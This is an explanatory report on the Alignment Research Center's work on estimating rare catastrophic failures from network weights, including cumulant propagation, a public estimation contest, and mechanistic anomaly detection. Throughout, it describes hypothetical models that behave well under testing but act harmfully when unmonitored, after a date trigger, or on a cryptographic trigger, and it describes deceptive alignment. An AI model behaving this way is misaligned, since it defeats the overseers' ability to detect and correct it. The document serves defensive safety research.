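The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use a model's weights to estimate how often it would fail. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that existing estimates of rare failures depend on finding inputs that cause them, and that the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly. A proof that no such input exists would make the search unnecessary, but nobody can yet produce one for a large model. ARC therefore aims for a heuristic argument, a reasoned estimate that rests on default assumptions and is revised when someone points out structure those assumptions miss.

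### The presumption of independence

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed the main default assumption, which is that events are independent unless there is a known reason why they are related. Under this assumption, one estimates the chance that several events all happen by multiplying their probabilities.

The probability of an event can be easy to estimate even when examples of it are impossible to find. SHA-256, for instance, is a standard hash function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Treating each bit as an independent coin toss gives a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion, that the output for a random input begins with 40 zeros. This estimate doesn't require finding such an input, which would take about a trillion attempts. The chance of one particular 256-bit output is just as easy to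 estimate, at 2⁻²⁵⁶, although no feasible search would ever find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton (2024) also use SHA-256 to make this point in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

Unlike a proof, the estimate can change with new information. Suppose someone shows that in a badly designed hash function the second bit always equals the first. The first 40 bits then involve only 39 coin tosses, and the estimate doubles to 2⁻³⁹. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a similar example with a small circuit. The circuit takes three random bits and outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of both being 1, so the presumption of independence gives 1/16. But both pairs contain x₂, so only three bits need to be 1, and the correct probability is 1/8.

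An overlooked connection can cause a much larger error in a safety estimate. Suppose a model acts harmfully only if ten internal checks all indicate that nobody is monitoring it, and each check gives that result on one input in a thousand. Treating the checks as independent gives an estimated chance of harm of 10⁻³⁰. But all ten will tend to give that result when nobody is in fact monitoring the model, so the true chance could be close to one in a thousand. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the search for structure finds such connections.

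The Center is working on the assumption that this structure always exists and can be found. Under its no-coincidence principle, if a computation behaves in a way that a simple heuristic argument makes extremely unlikely, the behavior has a structural reason that can be stated fairly briefly. For example, a random rearrangement of the eight possible values of three bits has a 1 in 40,320 chance of leaving every value where it was. If a complicated circuit leaves every value unchanged, one would look for a reason, such as its second half undoing its first.

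The evidence for the principle comes mostly from mathematics. Researchers at the Center examined many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a short heuristic argument for them. One exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s with that many rows in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Most mathematicians believe it, but the researchers found no simple reason why it should be true. David Matolcsi, who worked at the Center until January 2025, considers this an awkward problem for a research programme that depends on the principle.

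### Low probability estimation

Wu and Hilton define the task of low probability estimation as follows. Let D be a formally specified distribution of inputs, M a model, and C a rule that outputs 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D,

when this probability is too small to measure with an affordable number of samples.

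*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that works out the current year from its input, behaves well if the year is before 2032, and does something completely different from 2032 onward. Testers could give it newspaper articles dated 2032, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies in them and continue to behave well. Writing one convincing article may be too hard. It is easier to write a template that fills in the president's name and other details at random, so that at least a few of the possible articles would be convincing.

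Suppose the model has three neurons that each detect one of these details, and the bad behaviour occurs when all three are active. An estimator that finds this structure in the weights can assign a probability to the bad behaviour even if no article in the test activates all three neurons. The developer could then train the model to lower that probability.

The method connects to goals mainly through the choice of input distribution. Wu and Hilton suggest using one broad enough to give a nonzero probability to every input the model could receive in use. If a hidden objective would lead to a catastrophe on any of those inputs, a good enough estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be above zero. However, the estimate would not identify the objective, and it would miss an objective that a model pursues through outputs that C permits. A very broad distribution also includes inputs on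 which a harmless model might produce a catastrophic output by accident, so Wu and Hilton say the definition of catastrophe would have to be demanding enough to exclude accidents.

### Experiments on small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the model predicting one particular token as the most likely next token. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random Spanish words or pieces of Python code, with each token drawn independently. For each model and distribution, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have missed the target token.

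Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a trigger word appears in one input in a million, and the target token follows in 10% of those cases. If a tester drew inputs so that half contained the word, about 5% of the samples would produce the target. Each of these would count as two millionths of a hit, because the new distribution makes the word 500,000 times as common. The estimate would be 0.05 × 0.000002, or one in ten million, which is the true rate. One method separately raised the probability of each token that made the target more likely. The other changed one token at a time in a longer search, so it could find combinations of tokens that work together.

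The main white-box method, quadratic logit decomposition, applied the presumption of independence to activations. It recorded the activations just before the model's output layer and split each set into two parts, chosen to be uncorrelated. It then combined every first part with every second part as if the two were independent, which turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A simpler white-box method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

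Both versions of importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than the best constant guess, which represents what ordinary sampling could achieve. In *Low Probability Estimation*, one of a series of posts about the Center's research, Matolcsi describes this as a negative result for the Center's approach. But the experiment was a weak test of what can be learned from weights, because quadratic logit decomposition used only the last hidden layer and still started from samples.

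The scoring also affects how the methods rank. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that can handle zeros. Importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, because none of its sampled inputs produced them.

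Parulekar and Liu also added a method that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, an event with a one in a billion chance can be split into nine stages that each have a one in ten chance. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token and makes random changes to copies of them. With a score that treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition did better with a score that penalised underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. An auditor who worries most about missing a danger may prefer that kind of error.

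These results fall far short of an audit. Parulekar and Liu caution that their method may reach activations that no actual text would produce, and that its estimates are not certified bounds. Both experiments also covered only single tokens, and a developer could block a dangerous token. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, estimates the chance of a harmful full answer, but only for a fixed query. They draw answers from a version of the model steered towards unsafe behaviour, and then reweight them.

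Wu and Hilton remain interested in white-box methods for two reasons. First, importance sampling requires finding an input that causes the failure, which may be impossible if the trigger is something like a particular hash output. Second, training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, which developers already do. A white-box estimate could provide a training signal even when nobody can find a failing input.

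### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Center adopted a more general goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Let M be a type of network, combined with a catastrophe detector, and let θ be its weights. The combined system takes a context c and a random input x. The quantity to estimate is the average of M(c, x) over x. The principle states that for each type of network there is an estimator G, and for every choice of weights there is an explanation π of about the same size as θ or smaller, such that for every tolerance ε:

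- G takes about as long as running the network 1/ε² times;
- averaged over random contexts, G's squared error is no more than one would expect from 1/ε² random samples;
- G is mechanistic.

With ε at 0.01, for example, G can take as long as 10,000 runs and must be at least as accurate as 10,000 samples. If there were only one average to estimate, π could contain the answer. The context prevents this because no short explanation can list the answers for a huge number of contexts, so π has to describe structure that helps with all of them.

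A mechanistic estimate cannot assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose a function has 2³⁰ possible inputs and a simple heuristic argument puts its average output at 0. If someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, a sampling estimate would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2³⁰, or about one in ten million, because the 100 results don't change the estimate for the other inputs unless there is a structural reason to connect them. If the function really does always output 1, the Center expects that a short explanation exists, and G needs that explanation to reach the right answer.

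The rule makes sense for a model that may behave differently outside a test, though it seems perverse for ordinary statistics. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* also applies it to parts of a model. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator must not treat them as correlated in general. It may examine randomly chosen inputs, as long as it infers nothing about the rest. But the Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can yet prove or refute the principle.

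*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) develops a family of estimators that follow the rule. The estimators start with a simple description of the inputs, such as a bell curve, and calculate how the first layer changes it. They then replace the result with the closest description of the same kind and move on to the next layer. A more detailed version, cumulant propagation, can outperform sampling on networks with random weights.

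The Center uses an example to explain why such an estimator could do as well as sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple argument predicts 50%. Detecting the difference takes about 10,000 samples. If the difference arises because the circuit uses some inputs more than once, π can describe the reuse. If instead only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, π can list the ten bits, and G can then evaluate the circuit on every combination.

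Matching sampling is too weak a standard for rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion and G is given as much time as 10,000 runs of the network. Sampling would have a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹³. An estimator that always answers "zero" has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸, so it meets the accuracy condition while providing no warning. The Center hopes that an estimator which matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, because they contain so much structure. It illustrates this with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the conditions separately, and multiplying the estimates gives 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that probability directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples. The principle itself does not guarantee that an estimator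 will exploit such structure.

### Learning the explanation during training

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. In the version of the principle that the Center calls "train and explain", an explaining algorithm observes the whole training process and builds π as the network learns. This may take about as long as training, which would roughly double the total computation. The estimator has to be able to use π, but people don't have to understand it, and it could be as large and as incomprehensible as the network.

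In 2026, Christiano described the idea in slightly different terms. He imagines a family of estimators Gₘ(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is an explanation, and m is the amount of computation available. π can be empty if X comes from a random network, but for a trained network with a trillion parameters, π should also have roughly a trillion parameters and should help with typical questions about that network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need about n more bits of explanation. Details with no structure behind them don't belong in π, and the estimator handles them by using more computation.

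The Center's intended pipeline has four steps:

1. The explaining algorithm observes training and records structure as it forms in the weights.
2. It turns that structure into the explanation π.
3. The estimator uses the weights, π and a description of the input distribution D to estimate the probability of catastrophe.
4. One optimisation process adjusts D to raise the estimate, while another adjusts the model to lower it.

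The catastrophe detector doesn't have to be fast enough for everyday use. For example, it could be a group of trusted AI systems that investigate each output at length. A more capable model might still fool them, and the Center hopes to address this by also flagging outputs produced for unusual internal reasons. The Center wants to observe training because someone could scramble the finished weights so thoroughly that no practical analysis would reveal their structure.

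Most of the pipeline does not exist yet. The Alignment Research Center says that it does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify structure and turn it into a useful explanation, and that continued failure here would be a serious warning sign. Its *AlgZoo* presents trained networks with only 8 to 1,408 parameters as challenging test cases for explaining networks completely.

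### Objections and replies

Matolcsi's most general objection, from 2025, is that some facts have no explanation inside a network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing in its weights explains how Obama became president. The explaining algorithm has to accept such facts as given. But if it also accepts "this model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" as given, the explanation is useless for detecting deception.

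Christiano replied in 2026 that the Center now distinguishes between computation and data. It aims to explain everything a network computes and to accept unexplained facts, preferably simple ones, only about the data that come from outside. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple pattern, whereas the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. In chess, his example of the change, the Center now thinks an estimator should be able to deduce how much losing the queen reduces a model's chance of winning against a given opponent. It once thought it might have to accept the queen's value as an unexplained fact.

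This is a reasonable criterion, but nobody has shown that it works. Christiano says the Center will test the criterion once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, such as a Python interpreter. The Center also assumes that it can safely learn about the data from samples, because training may have shaped a model to fool people but nothing has shaped the outside world to do so. This assumption would fail if an attacker had planted examples in the data.

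A related objection is that the algorithm may use up its compute on explanations that are irrelevant to deception. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not connected the two. An algorithm rewarded for simpler explanations might try to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity and run out of compute before it reaches anything relevant to deception. In 2025, Matolcsi considered this problem crucial and saw no plan for solving it.

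Christiano answers that the new formulation mostly avoids the problem. The algorithm no longer has to choose which behaviours to explain, because π describes all the structure that training put into the model. The estimator's computation handles anything else. He accepts that there is still a choice of which facts about the environment to learn, and proposes learning whatever is needed to predict how well the model performs. This replaces the question of priorities with a much more ambitious goal. Christiano says the changes make the programme look harder at the start but more plausible later on.

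Matolcsi also argues that an estimate can be correct but too small to be useful. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two unknown primes. A model could behave well until its input contains those primes, which it could easily check by multiplying them. Any distribution that people can sample from today would give the correct primes an extremely low probability, since otherwise people could factor the number by drawing samples and checking them. Even a perfect estimator would therefore give a negligible risk, and training to reduce that estimate would probably not stop the model from misbehaving when it receives the primes.

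Christiano does not address this objection in his 2026 reply. The Center's partial answer is to allow distributions that nobody can sample from, such as "pairs of primes whose product is RSA-2048". Hilton similarly suggests that one could specify "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros" without being able to produce any. The trigger would then be common under D, and the estimate could be large. But the estimator would have to work on inputs that nobody has seen, and the search for D would still have to find the right kind of trigger. Matolcsi wrote that he knew of no proposed solution for the worst case.

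Choosing D is difficult even without cryptography. *Where did D go?* compares the problem to testing a system that will operate in a partly unknown environment. An attacker who knows that environment better than the defender can use a signal that the defender never thought to test. Matolcsi adds that estimating failures in real use may require information that the weights don't contain. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, about one prompt in 125 billion would have all three, but they may well occur together in real prompts, and how often they do depends on the people writing them.

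According to Matolcsi, the Center responds that an estimate only needs to be as good as the model's own information about such correlations. A model waiting for an opportunity to act must have some way to recognise one. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but after a year at the Center he still could not say precisely what it means for an estimator to have as much information as a model. Without a precise definition, nobody can check whether an estimator meets this standard.

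### Christiano's odds

When Christiano returned to the Center as executive director in August 2026, he gave the programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extending the method to models trained on real data, and answering questions about models' behaviour that researchers cannot answer by sampling.

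He divides the programme into two bets. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely to be true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Allowing for the high chance of failure, he estimates that the Center's work over the next few years reduces that risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that the Center will find out within 6 to 12 months.

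Matolcsi puts the chance of success at about 0%, though he says this may sound overconfident. He reports that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. Even while recruiting for the Center, Christiano gave the programme only a 10% chance of success. The two men disagree more about whether a small chance is worth pursuing than about whether success is likely.

### What a checker would get

Suppose the programme succeeds and a developer publishes an estimate that its model has a one in a trillion chance of causing a catastrophe on a distribution D. Anyone who has the weights, the explanation, the detector, the description of D and enough computing power can run the public estimator and check whether it gives the same number. A match would show that the developer reported the estimator's result honestly, but not that the result is accurate for this model.

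The accuracy promised by the "train and explain" version is an average over contexts and over the random choices made in training. The average error can be small even when the error is large on a few training runs, and the checker cannot tell whether the published model came from one of them. A developer might also train many models and release the one with the lowest estimate. The promise would then apply only if the explaining algorithm also had access to that selection process.

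The Center does not require the estimator to verify the explanation π, which creates a further problem. Suppose training tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually high. The explaining algorithm can record this in π, but there may be no short way to prove it, so the estimator has to use the statement without checking it. This is acceptable if the same person runs both algorithms, but not if the developer supplies π and has an interest in a low estimate, because a false statement in π could lower the number. An outsider could avoid this by observing or repeating the training run, but either would require access to the developer's training process, and repeating the run would cost at least as much as the original.

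The Center has considered a version in which the estimator can verify π. This version would multiply the time the estimator is allowed by the size of the network's weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, the calculation could take about a trillion times as long, which the Center does not expect to be feasible.

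## The test of sample-free estimation on random networks

The clearest success of the Center's programme so far concerns untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates a random network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs. For wide networks with few layers, the estimate is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. This result is a special case of the matching sampling principle.

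### Estimating one network's average output

The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest standard kind of neural network. Each hidden layer multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n table of weights, then applies a fixed activation function to each result. A last table of weights produces the n outputs. The network's width is n, and its depth L is the number of hidden layers. Most experiments use the ReLU activation function. Each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common way to set up a ReLU network before training.

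An input X consists of n independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Given the weights θ of one particular network M_θ, the task is to estimate

E[M_θ(X)],

the average of each output over random inputs. The weights stay fixed throughout. Much of the theory of wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights, which describes a typical network but can't distinguish one network from another.

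Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs of the network to reach a mean squared error of about ε². In a network of width n, each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so the total time per layer is on the order of n²/ε². With a width of 256 and ε at 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs and about 655 million multiplications per layer.

### Cumulants

The algorithm describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants, numbers that summarise the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of three variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. If all three are the same variable, it measures how lopsided that variable's distribution is.

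The general definition of cumulants, written κ, expresses the average of a product as a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into groups. For two variables, E[XY] = κ[X]κ[Y] + κ[X, Y]. Three variables can be grouped in five ways, and κ[X, Y, Z] is what remains of E[XYZ] after subtracting the other four terms. A Gaussian distribution's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from being Gaussian.

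### Cumulant propagation step by step

Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced cumulant propagation in 2022. The method starts with the cumulants of the input, where each number has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and all other cumulants are zero. It then calculates how each operation in the network changes these cumulants.

Multiplication by a weight matrix W is the easy step, and the calculation is exact. If the activations have means μ and covariances Σ, the outputs have means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ. Cumulants of order k change in the same way, with k copies of W.

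The activation function is harder. Consider one neuron in the first layer. It adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, so its value z is Gaussian with mean 0 and a variance equal to the sum of its squared weights. That sum is close to n × 2/n = 2. Suppose it is exactly 2. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the mean of the result is

E[ReLU(z)] = √2 / √(2π) = 1/√π ≈ 0.564.

The average of z² is 2, and the positive half of the distribution contributes half of that, so the average of ReLU(z)² is 1. The variance is 1 − 0.564², or about 0.682. Sampling would need about 6,800 draws to estimate the mean to within 0.01.

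A neuron in the second layer multiplies 256 of these outputs by its own weights and adds them up. The sum might have a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.36. If the algorithm treats it as Gaussian, the same kind of integral gives a mean of about 0.97 after ReLU. For another neuron whose sum has a mean of −0.8 and the same variance, the mean after ReLU would be about 0.17. The estimator has to get these differences between neurons right, and they depend on the particular weights of this network.

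The algorithm also has to track how neurons vary together. If two neurons' values are jointly Gaussian with covariance C, their covariance after the activation function is a power series in C. Two first-layer neurons in a network of width 256 typically have a covariance of around 0.125. For ReLU, the first term of the series then contributes 0.031 and the second only 0.0006. Covariances are smaller in wider networks, so an algorithm that keeps just the first term becomes more accurate as the width grows.

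That shortcut fails for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself. In that case C is 2, and the first term gives 0.5 instead of the correct 0.682. Increasing the width does not reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such terms separately, using powers of the activation function. When the highest order they track is odd, they also add a single total from the next order up. When they removed both adjustments, the mean squared error stopped falling with width and the method lost its advantage over sampling.

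### Higher orders and the factorized version

The output of a ReLU is far from Gaussian, because half of its values are exactly zero in the example above. A sum of many such outputs is much closer to Gaussian, but some lopsidedness remains and affects the next layer. Tracking third- and fourth-order cumulants corrects for this. Wu and colleagues find that for networks of large width n, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where K is the highest order tracked. At a width of 256, each extra order can reduce the error by a factor of up to 256, ignoring constants.

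The amount of computation rises just as quickly. A network of width 256 has 256³, or about 16.8 million, third-order cumulants per layer. At width n, carrying them through one table of weights takes on the order of n⁴ steps. The factorized version of the algorithm reduces this to n³ without changing the answer. *Everything we tried*, by the contest entrant 504aldo, explains how this works for the third order. Each activation layer adds some non-Gaussianity, which the later weights carry forward. The algorithm can record each addition as a few n × n tables instead of writing out the full n × n × n table. But the number of records grows with depth, so the total work grows with the square of the depth rather than in proportion to it.

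### The theorems

The main theorems concern networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. As the width n grows, there is an estimator whose squared error for each output, averaged over the random weights, is on the order of ε²:

- The basic version takes time on the order of n²/ε², the same as sampling. The tolerance ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.
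- The factorized version takes time on the order of n/ε², provided that ε² is also no larger than the order of 1/n².

For example, with a width of 1,000 and ε of 0.001, sampling needs a million runs of about a million multiplications per layer, or 10¹² in total. The factorized bound is 10⁹, ignoring constants that could be large.

ReLU is not a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues believe that the proofs extend to it with more work. The average over weights matters more for an audit, because the theorem bounds only the average error across networks, and the error on one particular network can be much larger than ε². The theorem gives no guarantee for weights that a developer chose for some purpose.

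### The experiments

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256. They ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find the correct answers. They measured computation in floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic.

With 4 hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With 2 hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With 8 hidden layers, the algorithm began to do worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Sampling with more evenly spread inputs improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

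These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware.

The algorithm's advantage grew for rare events. To test these, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if a neuron's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling at that budget does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about one in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% at probabilities near one in 570,000, and it continued to beat every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 100 times smaller than that.

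This improves on the earlier experiments with small transformers, where the white-box methods lost to importance sampling. But the rare event here is easy to estimate, because a neuron's value in a wide random network is almost Gaussian and the chance that it exceeds 3 depends smoothly on its mean, variance and a few corrections. A hidden trigger in a trained model need not be predictable from such quantities.

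Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, a developer can also use them for training. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher was a random network of width 16, the student had width 8, and both had 4 hidden layers. At each step they used the weights to estimate the average difference between the two networks' outputs, then adjusted the student to reduce it. This method, which they call mechanistic distillation, worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation per step. They suggest the estimates may get worse as the student's weights become less random.

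The Center mainly hopes that such training can teach a model to avoid failures too rare to sample. The experiment did not test this, because it involved no rare event.

### Depth

The error of cumulant propagation grows with depth, while the error of sampling does not. Wu and colleagues conjecture that cumulant propagation's mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. A network therefore has to be much wider than it is deep for the method to work well. In small, deep networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. Whether any sample-free method can match sampling on very deep random networks is an open problem.

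### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center ran a public contest on this problem with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants submitted programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average activation of every neuron in the last layer. They could use any method, including sampling, but the organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

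| Round | Closed in 2026 | Width | Hidden layers | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | June | 256 | 8 | None |
| Phase 1 | 31 July | 256 | 32 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | $100,000 |

The budget in each phase was enough to run the network about 65,000 times. A program's score was its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, with a minimum share of 10% in Phase 2. Lower scores were better. Most of the prize money was for the best scores, with first prizes of $25,000 and $50,000 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The Alignment Research Center also offered $10,000 and $20,000 for the best algorithmic idea. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour methods that work from the network's structure over heavy sampling and finely tuned constants.

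The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). *A technique census of Phase 1*, one entrant's survey of the published methods, describes several leading entries that ran the network on a fixed set of 66,048 directions, spread as evenly as possible. This works because doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so a formula can account for the input's length and only its direction has to vary.

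The census also reports that the error of the Center's third-order cumulant propagation method grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 with successive doublings of the depth, and that the method was unstable at 32 layers. The fourth-order method ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes a sample-free entry that scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ and a separate entry built for score, which the census lists at 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, or 18 times better. The better entry was a hybrid that ran the network on the fixed directions, then corrected the result with a cumulant-based calculation for the first few layers. The correction reduced the error by 17.6%.

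Better formulas might not have changed the outcome. jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running* describes a test in which one team replaced every approximation in the standard sample-free method with the exact value. Even this unattainable version would have placed only about fifth. His own measurements suggest that the network's shape was decisive. Simple sampling overtook the sample-free approach at about 24 layers in networks of width 64, but only beyond 48 layers at width 1,024.

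The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjecture of Wu and colleagues holds, this change would cut the error of a third-order method by a factor of about 500.

The change had a large effect. On 10 September, 504aldo's sample-free entry was tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard, with a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. He estimates that pure sampling scores about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on the same networks, more than 200 times worse. The standard third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the whole budget, so he devoted much of his work to compressing the records of non-Gaussianity from earlier layers. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all the code under his direction.

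One of his improvements shows that such a method can succeed without anyone fully understanding it. He found that part of the fourth-order correction was nearly proportional to the covariances, with a single constant for each layer, and using this pattern halved the error. He fitted the constants on eight public networks and considers it an open question why the pattern holds. The estimator runs no samples through the network being evaluated, but using it assumes that this network resembles those eight.

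The entries at the top of the September leaderboard were better still, but their developers had not published their methods. The leader's score was more than 400 times better than 504aldo's figure for pure sampling, so the leader probably did not use sampling alone, but may have combined it with another method. As of early December 2026, the organizers appear not to have published an official list of winners for either phase. The prizes depend on a private rerun with new networks, so the final rankings may differ from the public ones. After Phase 1, a final rescore removed two leading entries whose accuracy no published technique could explain.

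### From random networks to trained ones

An untrained network has no goals to find, because its computation doesn't tend to bring about any particular outcome. Its average output on random numbers matters only as a test of the estimator. It is still reasonable to require the Center's approach to succeed on random networks. If calculation from the weights couldn't beat sampling even on these, we would have little reason to expect it to work on a trained model.

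The Alignment Research Center compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so an estimator that works at the start of training might be updated after each training step. The rule for updating it would be the inductive step, which the Center expects to be much harder and has not yet found.

Training can create structure that the current algorithm ignores. Suppose four neurons each output 0 or 1 equally often, and the number of 1s is always even. Any three of them behave like independent coin tosses, so cumulants up to the third order don't capture the dependence among the four. Suppose a trained model contains twenty such groups and takes a harmful action whenever the count is even in all of them. The count is always even, so the model always takes the action. An estimator that tracks only three orders would assume that each group's count is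 even half the time, and so estimate the probability of the action at about one in a million.

Tracking the fourth order would reveal this pattern, but training could produce a similar one involving five neurons, or fifty, and a large model has too many combinations to track them all. The Center therefore wants to give the estimator some "advice" that identifies which combinations matter. One idea is for the advice to be a compressed description of the trained weights, treating them as a random draw from a more structured distribution. The Center doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a model might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and a description of the original weights might then reveal little about the scrambled ones.

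Wu and colleagues note that Fischer and colleagues used means and covariances in 2022 to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. That work had no comparable guarantee of accuracy. Real data also pose a problem, because the algorithm needs a formula for the input distribution, and no one has a formula for the text that people send to a language model.

The Center writes that good estimates of this kind for the most advanced models should make it possible to catch deceptive alignment during training. A deceptively aligned model behaves as intended in training but pursues a different objective later. The claim is plausible if someone can specify the harmful behaviour and the conditions in which it would appear. But it also requires accurate estimates for trained models, and the random-network results are not direct evidence that such estimates are possible.

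An outsider who has the weights of a random network can run the estimator and check its estimate against many samples, as the contest did. Sampling could not provide that check for a rare failure in a trained model, so the outsider would have to rely on a theorem, and the existing theorems assume random weights. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the method to trained or adversarially chosen networks will probably require access to the training history or the selection process.

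## Flagging outputs produced for unusual internal reasons

Estimating rare failures from the weights requires a description of the inputs the model will receive. Mechanistic anomaly detection, another of the Alignment Research Center's proposals, avoids this requirement by examining each output as the model produces it. A detector flags an output if its internal causes differ from those behind the model's behaviour on trusted inputs, where people are confident the model behaved well.

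### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a vault that contains a diamond. Cameras watch the diamond, and an AI model predicts what they will show if the security system carries out a given plan. A planning program tries many plans and picks one that the model predicts will end with the cameras showing the diamond in place. Some plans that pass this test keep the diamond safe, but others let a robber take it and leave a photograph of it in front of the lens. The predicted images look the same either way, so an auditor can't tell from them whether the diamond is safe.

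The model probably has to represent the photograph somewhere in its activations to predict the images correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting this kind of information out of a model. One could train the model to answer the question "Is the diamond safe?" on cases that people have labelled. But it might instead learn to answer whether a person watching the cameras would believe the diamond is safe. The two questions have the same answer in every case that people can label correctly from the images, so the labels don't determine which one the model learns to answer.

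### Christiano's proposal

Christiano suggested another approach in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It has four steps:

1. Collect trusted inputs on which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation π, in terms of the weights and the inputs, of why the model predicts images of a diamond on these inputs.
3. When the model predicts such images for a new input, check whether π accounts for this prediction too.
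4. If it doesn't, flag the plan as suspicious.
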